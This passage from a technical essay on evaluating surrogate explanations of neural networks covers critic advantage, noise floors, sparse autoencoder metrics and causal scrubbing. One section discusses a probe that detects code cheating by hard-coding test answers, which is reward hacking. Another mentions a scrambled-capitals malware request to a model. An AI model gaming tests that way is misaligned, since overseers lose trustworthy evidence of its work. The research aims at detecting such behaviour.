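| 10 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | over 0.99 |

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found the same accumulation in real language models. Their method checks whether a company that sells access to a model really runs the model it advertises. A company could cheat to save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. The method replays the text on a trusted copy with the same random seed and scores how far each token departs from the copy's choice. When the deviation is minor, more than 95% of tokens often match exactly, so a single token is rarely informative. But over 300 tokens, the method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. (The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a classifier ranks examples from two sources, from 0.5 for guessing to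 1 for perfect separation.) Quantizing only the model's cache of earlier tokens is a subtler change, and it typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

An advantage close to 1 on long texts is therefore a poor way to compare surrogates. One surrogate might have a tenth of another's error per token, yet both could score above 0.99. Shorter texts would separate them. If the researcher has access to both systems' token probabilities, the divergence per token is better still, since it does not saturate with length.

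### What each kind of access reveals

In the film-review example, the critic saw both the review and the label. If it saw only the label, the best critic's advantage would fall from 0.10 to 0.04, because the network calls 480 of the 1,000 reviews positive and the original word list calls 520 positive. Most of the list's errors cancel out in these totals. If "not good" and "not bad" were equally common, the errors would cancel completely and the advantage would be zero, even though the list gets every negation wrong.

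*A Surrogate Detector Model for the MINERvA Open Dataset* (Dey, Himmel and colleagues, 2026) reports both versions of the test for a surrogate that imitates the simulation of a neutrino detector. The simulation turns a list of particles into the measurements the detector would record. A classifier given only seven of these measurements had an AUC of 0.504. When it was also given a summary of the particles that had entered the detector, its AUC rose to 0.511. An uninformative classifier's AUC would fluctuate by about 0.001, so adding the summary made a small but real difference.

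Internal activations can reveal much more than outputs. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version of their method that compares compressed activations. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens instead of 300. But this version cannot check how the tokens were chosen. A dishonest company could write any text it liked, compute the correct activations for that text and pass, so the critic needs to check the outputs as well as the activations.

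A fair critic sees only the internal quantities that the explanation claims to reproduce. Comparing activations makes sense when the surrogate is a sparse autoencoder, which has activations to compare, but not when it is a decision tree, which has none. A critic could recognise the tree by its missing activations without learning anything about the explanation. It could recognise a circuit in the same way if the removed components' activations were all zero.

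Interventions can reveal that a component is necessary when ordinary inputs never do, as with the omitted node in the two-node example. The researcher has to decide which interventions count, because some push a network into states that no real input would produce. An explanation's failure to predict those states may not matter to someone who wants to explain everyday behaviour.

| What the critic sees | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
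|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Wrong proportions of answers, unusual wording | Errors that cancel across inputs |
| Inputs and outputs | Wrong answers to particular inputs | A right answer for the wrong reason |
| Activations as well | Internal states that differ on ordinary inputs | Backup components, errors made after the measured layer |
| Responses to interventions | Backup components, wrong causal links | Parts of the network that no intervention touched |

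More information never lowers the best possible critic's advantage, since that critic can ignore anything irrelevant. A trained critic may do worse with more information because it has to learn what to ignore.

A surrogate may also have to be larger if critics can query it freely. If critics of size s can make q queries each, the predictor that Dwork and colleagues construct to pass their tests has size s·q^{O(1/ε²)} instead of about s/ε², and it grows very quickly as the tolerance ε shrinks. A particular network may need a smaller surrogate, but one that passes critics with free access could still be too large for people to read.

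### Differences that do not matter

A critic can use any difference, including trivial ones. Sun and colleagues also tested five commercial chatbots, among them ChatGPT and Claude, and their classifier identified the source of an answer 97.1% of the time. They then replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as bold type and bullet points. A classifier trained on the formatting alone was still right 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If a researcher wants to explain how a chatbot chooses which facts to mention, a critic that recognises its bullet points will produce a high score for reasons unrelated to that choice.

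One remedy is to make the outputs coarser. Sun and colleagues had another language model rewrite the answers. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy to 91.4%, and summarising lowered it to 58.1%. Rewriting both systems' outputs in the same way cannot raise the best critic's advantage, because the critic could have done the rewriting itself. The 58.1% therefore reflects differences that remain after summarising, such as what the chatbots talk about. But a summary may also remove an important difference, such as a warning that the original system gives and the surrogate never does.

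Rounding numerical outputs also hides most small differences from the critic. If two scores always differ by 0.001 and the scores are spread evenly, rounding to one decimal place leaves them different about 1% of the time, and the best critic's advantage falls from 1 to about 0.01. The researcher can instead set a tolerance and count only differences that exceed it.

The right tolerance depends on the use. The AUC of 0.511 that Dey and colleagues found was about eleven standard errors above chance, so the surrogate and the simulation certainly differ. They traced most of the difference to the reconstructed position of the collision. Their analysis uses this position only to decide whether a collision happened inside a large region of the detector, and they showed that the difference had a negligible effect on that decision.

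Another option is to restrict the critic. *Model Equality Testing (2024)* compares samples of text using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are. The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. The paper's preferred kernel compares texts position by position. It cannot separate every pair of distributions, but with small samples it is good at detecting common changes such as quantization, watermarking and further training.

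*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that the right restriction can even improve a measure. Some measures of the difference between two sets of images failed when they compared pixels but worked when they compared features computed by an image classifier.

Of these remedies, coarser outputs with a strong critic seem preferable to detailed outputs with a weak one, because it is easy to see what rounding or summarising removes. It is much harder to state what a small network fails to detect, which may include the omission that matters.

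### The noise floor

Even a perfect surrogate can score above zero, so the critic needs a baseline. The simplest baseline measures only the effect of chance. *Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC (2026)* tests whether a learned surrogate correctly models how an experimental uncertainty distorts simulated collisions. It retrains its classifier 1,000 times with randomly shuffled source labels to measure how far the AUC strays from 0.5 by chance. The classifier easily detected the distortion before the surrogate corrected for it, but its AUC was about 0.5 afterwards.

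Shuffling cannot reveal a leak, because it also destroys the clue the leak provides. If the surrogate's answers all end with a line break and the network's do not, the critic will score perfectly just by detecting the line break. A better check is to collect two sets of answers from the network and pass one through the software that processes the surrogate's answers. The true distance between the two sets is then zero, so if the critic beats chance, the procedure has a fault.

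A more generous baseline compares the target model with an equivalent copy. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change a model's output slightly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that always picked the most probable token still gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input. They therefore pool results from several graphics chips and setups that they consider equivalent, and flag only deviations larger than those within the pool.

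Deciding what counts as equivalent takes judgement. For one of their three models, a popular software library produced deviations about as large as those from storing the cache at lower precision, so they left the library out of the pool. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)*, which audits companies that sell access to language models, similarly found that a two-sample test can measure a large distance between instances of the same model, even with a reputable provider.

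Reporting the floor next to the surrogate's score is better than subtracting it. Suppose the surrogate is 0.10 from the target model and an equivalent copy is 0.04 from it. By the triangle inequality, the surrogate's distance from the copy could be anything between 0.06 and 0.14.

### Planted omissions

A noise floor shows how often the critic raises a false alarm. To find out what the critic misses, the researcher can deliberately leave out a known amount of information. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on measures of image quality. They took real images and collapsed some clusters of similar ones towards a single example, which imitates a generator that lacks variety. A good measure should report a larger difference as more clusters collapse, but two of the measures reported a smaller one when they were used to compare pixels.

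*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data? (2021)* describes a similar test that replaces more and more of the handwritten digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Two existing measures that check only which images are possible did not detect this as long as each digit still appeared occasionally. A surrogate with the same fault would give every kind of answer the network gives, but some of them far too rarely.

Both experiments tested measures for image generators, but the method also applies to explanations. The researcher starts with an exact copy of the target model and damages it in a known way. For a classifier, the copy could give the wrong label on a random 3% of inputs. The true distance is then exactly 0.03, and a critic with an advantage of 0.01 has detected a third of it. A second copy could have the same true distance but make all its errors on sentences with a negation. A trained critic would probably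 detect these errors more easily because it can learn the rule. The test should therefore use several kinds of omission, preferably ones that resemble what the explanation might have missed.

A critic can detect an omission only if it affects the surrogate's behaviour. Dey and colleagues removed all 337,617 examples of one type of collision from the training data of a second surrogate. The critic still could not tell the surrogate's output for such collisions from the simulation's, with AUCs of 0.505 and 0.499 and a statistical resolution of 0.004. The surrogate had learned from other collisions how the detector responds to particles, so its behaviour had no omission that a critic should have found.

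### A precedent from brain research

The NeuroAI Turing Test by Feather and colleagues shows how to turn a noise floor into a pass mark. The researcher records several animals' brain responses X_i to the same stimuli, obtains the model's responses X_m, and chooses a measure M of the distance between two sets of responses. This gives two collections of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \ne j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}.$$

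The model passes if its distances are not systematically larger and a two-sample test finds no significant difference between the collections. M corrects for noise because the same brain responds differently each time it sees the same picture. This correction removes variation within one brain, leaving variation between brains as the standard.

In the rodent medial entorhinal cortex, which is involved in navigation, models match the animals almost as well as the animals match each other, but they fall far short of this in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues answer the objection that the test is too lenient by saying that sparse or noisy recordings make brains look less alike than they are, which they see as a fault of the data that better recordings would fix. They answer the objection that the test is too strict by saying that models have already largely met the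 standard in some areas.

The first reply leaves a statistical problem, because a model passes partly when a test finds no difference, and a small test can easily miss one. With three animals and a symmetric measure, each collection contains three distances. A rank-sum test, one of the options Feather and colleagues suggest, cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.1 from so few distances, however bad the model is. At the usual 5% level, only the comparison of sizes could fail the model. A surrogate for a neural network should instead have to meet a stated limit on its distance, with enough data to show that it does.

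A researcher could apply the idea to neural networks by training several copies of the target model from different random starting points and letting a critic compare them with each other and with the surrogate. This standard would be reasonable for explaining what such training usually produces, but too lenient for explaining one particular network, such as the one a bank uses to score loans. If that network treats one group of applicants unusually and its retrained copies do not, a surrogate that leaves out the unusual treatment would still pass, because it would differ from the network no more than the copies do.

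### What to report with the score

An advantage of 0.2 can describe a good surrogate or a terrible one. To make the number interpretable, a report should state:

- the distribution of inputs, any interventions, and the class of surrogates allowed;
- the form of the answers, including their length, any rounding or rewriting, and how many the critic saw at a time;
- what else the critic saw, and whether it could query the surrogate or read its code;
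- the critic's architecture and training data, and how the score changed when either grew;
- the advantage on held-out data, with its margin of error;
- the noise floor, and what counted as an equivalent copy;
- the planted omissions, and how much of each the critic found.

A report on a surrogate of a model that summarises news might give the following results, with invented numbers. On 10,000 held-out articles, a critic that saw each article and the first 50 tokens of its summary had an advantage of 0.22, plus or minus 0.02. Training the critic on four times as much data raised this to 0.23. The same critic scored 0.01 when it compared two runs of the model and 0.03 when the second run used different hardware. When the researchers inserted a false name into 5% of the model's own summaries, the critic scored 0.04 out of a possible 0.05.

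## Reconstruction error and loss recovered in sparse dictionaries

Researchers who explain language models with sparse dictionaries report three measures instead of a critic's advantage: how closely the dictionary rebuilds the model's activations, how many entries it needs, and how much the model's predictions worsen when it runs on the rebuilt activations. These measures take little compute and often look excellent, even for dictionaries that leave out a good deal.

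### The dictionary and its equations

Let x be the list of d activations that a model produces at one layer for one token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, give the basic form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The encoder turns x into a longer list h, with one number for each dictionary entry. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves most entries inactive. Each entry has a direction, which is a column of W_D. The decoder multiplies the directions by the numbers in h, adds them up and adds a fixed offset. The result x̂ is the reconstruction, and e = x − x̂ is the residual. Training minimises

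$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1,$$

where the second term adds up the numbers in h, so that a larger λ buys fewer active entries at the price of a larger error. A popular variant called TopK instead keeps the k largest numbers in h and sets the rest to zero.

A reconstruction error means little without L0, the average number of active entries. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active entry at a time, but it would be no more than a lookup table.

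A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point and leaves all the computation to the target model. A transcoder also stands in for some of the computation. Each layer of a typical language model first moves information between tokens, using a mechanism called attention, and then processes each token separately in a block called an MLP. The transcoder reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which an entry (they call it a feature) that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

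$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

Here x^ℓ is the model's state at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the features' activations, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the MLP's real output y^ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and y^ℓ over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

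### Unexplained variance

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where x̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a surrogate that always returns the average. Papers often report 1 − FVU as the variance explained.

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, noticed that some popular software, including the code behind SAEBench, instead divided each activation's squared error by that activation's squared distance from the mean, and then averaged the ratios. Suppose two activations lie at squared distances of 100 and 1 from the mean, with squared errors of 1 and 0.5. The formula above gives 1.5/101, or about 1.5% unexplained. Averaging the ratios gives (1% + 50%)/2, or 25.5%, because the activation near the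 mean counts as much as the distant one. Heimersheim found the two versions roughly proportional within a layer, so either can rank dictionaries there. But changing the definition moved some of Heimersheim's results by three to eight percentage points, enough to distort a comparison between papers.

The same experiment provided a baseline using k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group. With 4,096 or 16,384 groups, it explained 72% to 87% of the variance at two layers of Pythia-70M. This is about as much as a basic sparse autoencoder explains, although better autoencoders often exceed 90%. Heimersheim calls this a weekend experiment and does not count it as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders, but it does show that a surrogate can explain most of the variance without splitting activations into parts.

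A more serious problem comes from massive activations, which are enormous values that a few positions in the list take at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries on ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the score splits into

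$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.9%, so a dictionary that reconstructs this one direction well explains at least about 99.9% of the total variance, however well it reconstructs the rest. Delisle and Tan's dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The unexplained fraction was therefore about 890 times larger outside that direction than for the total.

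The dominant direction also distorts the explanation. A dictionary can rebuild this direction with one entry that points the same way, or with several that point partly that way and whose other components cancel. Each training run finds a different set of entries. On average, 47 of the 50 entries whose removal hurt the model most had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. A researcher who starts with the most important entries would therefore mostly be studying entries that another training run would not reproduce.

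To address this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries then recurred across runs, and the reconstructions did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions. Two Gemma-2 models, with 70% and 78% of their variance along one direction, did not show the reversal. When the researchers left out the first token of each text, the direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

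Even without a dominant direction, variance is a poor guide to how much a direction affects later layers. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimated how a small change at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B affects the final layer, on average over many texts. A few directions accounted for most of the effect. Squared error weights a residual of a given length equally whether it lies along one of these directions or along one that barely affects later layers.

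### Loss recovered

Loss recovered measures the damage to predictions. A language model's loss is its cross-entropy on real text, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The protocol in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is typical. It runs the model three times on the same 1,000 held-out text sequences of 128 tokens: once untouched, once with zeros in place of the activations at the chosen layer, and once with the reconstructions there. The score is

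$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{rec}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}.$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) equivalently defines loss recovered as one minus the share of the loss gap that remains. A dictionary that always returns zeros gets 0%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

Suppose the three losses are 3.0 nats per token for the untouched model, 11.0 with zeros and 3.2 with reconstructions. The score is 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%. But the reconstructions add 0.2 nats of loss per token, so the model on geometric average gives the correct next token only about 82% of its former probability. Over 100 tokens the added loss is 20 nats, which lowers the probability of the whole text by a factor of nearly 500 million.

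The score is high because the baseline is very poor. Replacing a middle layer's activations with zeros severely damages the model's predictions, so any reconstruction that avoids this recovers most of the gap in loss. If the researcher used the average activation instead, and the loss rose only to 5.0, the same dictionary would score 1.8/2.0, or 90%. With a baseline of 4.0 it would score 80%, even though the dictionary would add the same 0.2 nats of loss in every case.

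*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros, yet GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The paper argues for reporting this equivalent compute, which is easier to interpret. Calculating it requires an estimate of how loss falls with training compute for that family of models, which outsiders may not have. Any paper that reports loss recovered can also report the difference in nats between the loss with the reconstructions and the original loss.

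Averaging cross-entropy hides another kind of error. Cross-entropy compares the model's predictions with the text, so a reconstruction that makes the right token likelier in some places and less likely in others may leave the average unchanged. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions is never negative at any position, so differences in one place cannot cancel those in another. If the test text is sampled from the target model, the expected rise in loss equals this divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, a rise of 0.2 nats would then limit the advantage of a critic that sees one token at a time to √0.1, or about 0.32. This looks much worse than 97.5%, but it is an upper limit and the real advantage could be far lower.

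Good predictions also do not show that the dictionary has learned anything about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained dictionaries with versions in which the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values. The partly random versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence. A version whose random decoder directions could change only slightly closely matched fully trained ReLU dictionaries, and sometimes beat them. So a dictionary may preserve the model's behaviour even if its directions are mostly arbitrary, and a critic examining that behaviour could not detect this either.

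Karvonen and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion when they ran their benchmark on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did slightly worse on the usual trade-off between sparsity and fidelity but much better at keeping independent concepts in separate entries. They consider measuring this trade-off necessary but not sufficient for judging a dictionary.

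The score also depends on the text, so a percentage measured on one collection may not hold for another. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured the rise in loss on five collections, from web pages to simple children's stories. They report that dictionaries trained on web text were less consistent across the collections than dictionaries trained on text the model had generated.

### Error nodes, completeness and replacement

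Most dictionaries replace the activations at one layer, but Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model at once. Their largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features and about 88 active per token, had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When the model ran on these reconstructions, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easy cases. Errors accumulate because later features receive a state that earlier reconstructions have distorted.

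To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They record the difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs at each token and layer, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale activations. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. A critic that compared the two outputs would have an advantage of zero no matter how poor the features were, because the corrections contain whatever the features left out.

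The omission can still be measured within the explanation itself. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which they call error nodes. The edges show how strongly each node directly affects another. An error node affects other nodes but has no inputs, so a path traced back from the output ends unexplained if it reaches one.

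Two scores summarise how much of the graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes them clearly. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. Replacement is the fraction of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features alone. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

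$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total influence of every node on every other along paths of any length.

The completeness score gives partial credit for a path that an error node interrupts, which the replacement score does not count. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 60% of its input from the prompt and 40% from another error node. Only 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of the influence can be traced back to the prompt, so replacement is 0.48. Completeness is the weighted average of the two nodes' non-error input shares, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6)/1.8, or about 0.71.

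On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of separate per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ partly because separate transcoders need more steps to carry the same information, and each step adds a point where an error node can enter the path.

Making a graph easier to read also reduces its completeness. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph and count what they remove as error. For one prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (their default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

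A graph with a high score can still have a large gap, because it takes the attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, and no error node marks the omission. In other cases, error nodes do mark the gap. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals and the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

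### What the residual contains

There is good evidence that the residual has structure, unlike random noise, which might be harmless even when large. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits it into features missing from the dictionary, further error that is a linear function of the activation, and nonlinear error. Delisle and Tan, summarising this line of work, note that a linear function of the original activations predicts much of the residual. The nonlinear part raises the model's loss in proportion to its size, but contains fewer missing features and is harder for a new dictionary to learn. Optimising the active entries separately for each activation increased the variance explained but only slightly reduced the nonlinear error. A larger dictionary or a better encoder may therefore recover some of what is missing, but probably not all of it.

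Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a case in which most of a safety-relevant signal was in the residual. They used a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, here at layer 20 of the open model Qwen3-8B. Other researchers had trained it to tell correct code from code that cheats by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. The probe's score is a weighted sum, w·x, so it splits exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the residual:

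$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\hat{x} + w\cdot e.$$

The reconstruction supplied 1.00 (26%) of the total margin of 3.84, and the residual supplied 2.84 (74%). Removing the 50 dictionary entries that best accounted for the probe's score changed 32.7% of its classifications on reconstructions, but only 2.1% on the real activations. Someone who worked only with the reconstructions would have concluded that the probe relied on these entries.

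This was a side experiment with one probe and one public dictionary, and Tiwari and colleagues treat it as a boundary case that their method should screen out. Their main experiment, which used a different model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and a probe for truth, gives another reason for caution about the 74%. Removing entries that strongly affected the probe but ranked low for the model's own answers changed the answer to 6% of true-or-false statements, compared with 13% to 27% when the same number of entries that ranked high for both were removed. A probe can therefore detect information that the model hardly uses. Testing whether the missing 74% matters to Qwen3-8B's behaviour would require running the model on the reconstructions and checking whether it still cheats.

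Early results on how GPT-2 responds to reconstructions were mixed. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. A follow-up later that year used more realistic baselines and found the errors less abnormal. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) describe both results in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* and report their own test. They moved a real activation at an early layer of GPT-2 small towards a target in 100 small steps and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. The target was another real activation, a reconstruction of one, or a random point with matching mean and covariance.

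They compared the recorded steps using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It equals the advantage of the best critic that sees only the recorded step and applies a single cutoff. Between real activations and reconstructions, the statistic was 0.02 with steps of a fixed size and 0.11 with steps scaled to the distance. For random targets, it was 0.45 and 0.61. With two samples of 1,000, the size used in their main experiments, chance alone produces a value above about 0.06 one time in twenty, so of the two reconstruction values, only 0.11 is evidence of a difference.

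That result is favourable for sparse autoencoders, but it is old and comes from a small model, and a critic can detect very little from one summary number. A less quoted finding from the same study is more relevant to completeness. Giglemiani and colleagues also built synthetic activations by swapping the active entries for others that fire about equally often. These behaved less like real activations, with a statistic of 0.28, and matching the angles between entries reduced the statistic to 0.11. Which entries occur together therefore carries information that a list of entries with descriptions leaves out, even if every reconstruction is perfect.

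### Applying a critic to reconstructions

Asking a critic to tell real activations from reconstructions is a nearly useless test of reconstruction quality. Each reconstruction is an exact combination of a few known directions. In the text classifier described earlier, eight active entries and their strengths determine all 768 numbers in a reconstruction. A real activation would almost never match such a combination exactly, so a critic with access to the dictionary could in principle tell the two apart by checking for an exact match. The best possible advantage is therefore essentially 1, whether the dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained or 0.001%.

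The critic could also use cruder clues. For each code, a decoder that minimises squared error returns the average of the activations that share it, so reconstructions have less variance than real activations, by exactly the unexplained share. Heimersheim also mentions that sparse autoencoders behave very strangely when given their own reconstructions as input. A critic could run the encoder and look for this behaviour.

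Blurring the activations removes the exact match but brings back an old measure. Suppose the researcher adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in both x and x̂, and the critic knows the text and can compute both. Its best possible advantage is then

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|e\|}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This depends only on the length of the residual. The critic has become an elaborate way to measure reconstruction error, and it gives the same weight to directions that later layers ignore.

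It is more informative to run the target model's remaining layers on both the original and reconstructed activations and compare the outputs. These layers can remove differences that have no effect on the output, but they cannot create differences that were not in the activations. Any advantage a critic still has in telling the outputs apart therefore reflects a difference that affects the model's behaviour on those inputs. For a single next token, the total variation distance between the two predicted distributions gives this advantage without training a critic.

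A trained critic is worth training when the model generates its own text. Researchers compute loss recovered on human-written text, so each prediction follows a correct history, whereas a model generating text continues from its own choices. Suppose the reconstructions make the model slightly more likely to repeat a phrase. On human text, this might raise the loss by 0.01 nats per token, which is 99.9% recovered with the baseline above. When the model generates text, one repetition makes the next more likely, and after 200 tokens many continuations could be stuck in a loop. A critic that saw the prompt and the continuation would quickly learn to recognise these loops.

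To run this test, a researcher would have the model continue prompts using either its real activations or reconstructions at every token, with short continuations and a noise floor as before. The size of the critic's advantage for current dictionaries is unknown.

Some surrogates, such as the local replacement model, match the original model's outputs by construction, so a critic has to intervene on both models to find differences. Ameisen and colleagues changed the same features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues measured them with fixed formulas, but a critic could compare the next tokens that the two models choose after each intervention. Ameisen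 and colleagues also warn that a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different function, and would then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Which measure reveals which omission

Each measure can miss an omission that another one would reveal.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | Missing parts of the activation, even if the model never uses them on the test texts | Small parts with a large effect on the output |
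| Loss recovered | Missing parts that make predictions of the test text worse | Errors that cancel on average, and errors that build up in free writing |
| Completeness and replacement | Influence from the residual, even if the outputs match | The origin of attention patterns, and features that work differently from the original |
| A probe on the residual | A particular property that the dictionary has lost | Any property that nobody thought to test |
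| A critic of later behaviour | Unexpected changes in writing or in responses to interventions | Information that the tested behaviour does not use, and patterns the critic fails to learn |

The cheating probe shows why the table should include unexplained variance. If a model only cheats when a programming task has visible tests, a dictionary could drop the relevant information without changing the model's predictions on ordinary web text. Loss recovered would stay high, and a critic that saw only continuations of web text would not detect the omission. The residual would still contain the information, although it might account for only a tiny share of the variance.

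The simple measures are also easier to compute and reproduce than a critic's score. Unexplained variance needs only stored activations, and loss recovered needs three runs of the model. Neither depends on a classifier's architecture, training data or random seed. Karvonen and colleagues required every evaluation in their benchmark to be reproducible and to finish within one to two hours per dictionary, which made it feasible to test more than 200 dictionaries. Anyone can compare results that use the same model, layer, texts and baseline.

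Differences in loss are also more precise than a critic's advantage. The clean and reconstructed runs process the same tokens, so subtracting their losses removes most of the variation between texts. A critic's advantage, measured on 10,000 independent held-out examples, has a standard error of about 0.01, which is too large to distinguish a dictionary that scores 0.20 from one that scores 0.21. It makes sense to use the difference in nats to choose among many dictionaries during development, and to train critics only for the few that researchers intend to rely on.

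## Causal scrubbing and the errors an average hides

A dictionary describes what a network's activations contain. Many explanations go further and assign particular steps to particular components, such as one attention head comparing two counts and another copying the result. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test for such explanations. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies which activations a researcher can swap between inputs without changing the behaviour. The researcher makes those swaps and checks whether the behaviour changes, but usually measures only the average loss, which can stay the same while individual outputs change.

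### Swapping everything the hypothesis allows

The full method is in Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph G of the network's actual computation, in which each node is a step;
- a smaller graph I, the interpretation, whose nodes are steps that a person can understand;
- a map c that assigns each node of I to a node of G.

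A researcher who leaves a node of G out of the map claims that the node does not matter for the behaviour. The map specifies only which nodes correspond, and includes no rule for translating a value in I into an activation in G.

Suppose the input is three numbers. The hypothesis says that node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D checks whether at least one of them passed. Node C and the third number do not matter. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

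1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct label for computing the loss.
2. D should be true for this input, so draw another input for which D should be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A should be true and B false. Draw a separate input for each node that agrees on this, such as (6, 1, 2) for A and (9, 2, 5) for B.
4. Draw any input at all for C.
5. Do the same inside A and B. Only the first number should matter to A, so A's other two numbers come from a random input.
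6. Run the network forward on this mixture and compute the loss against the label from step 1.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such runs, and it should equal the ordinary loss if the hypothesis is true. The surrogate is the network itself, running on a scrambled mixture of inputs. Chan and colleagues prove that this mixture is as random as possible (maximum entropy), given that each node of I must still receive its usual distribution of inputs.

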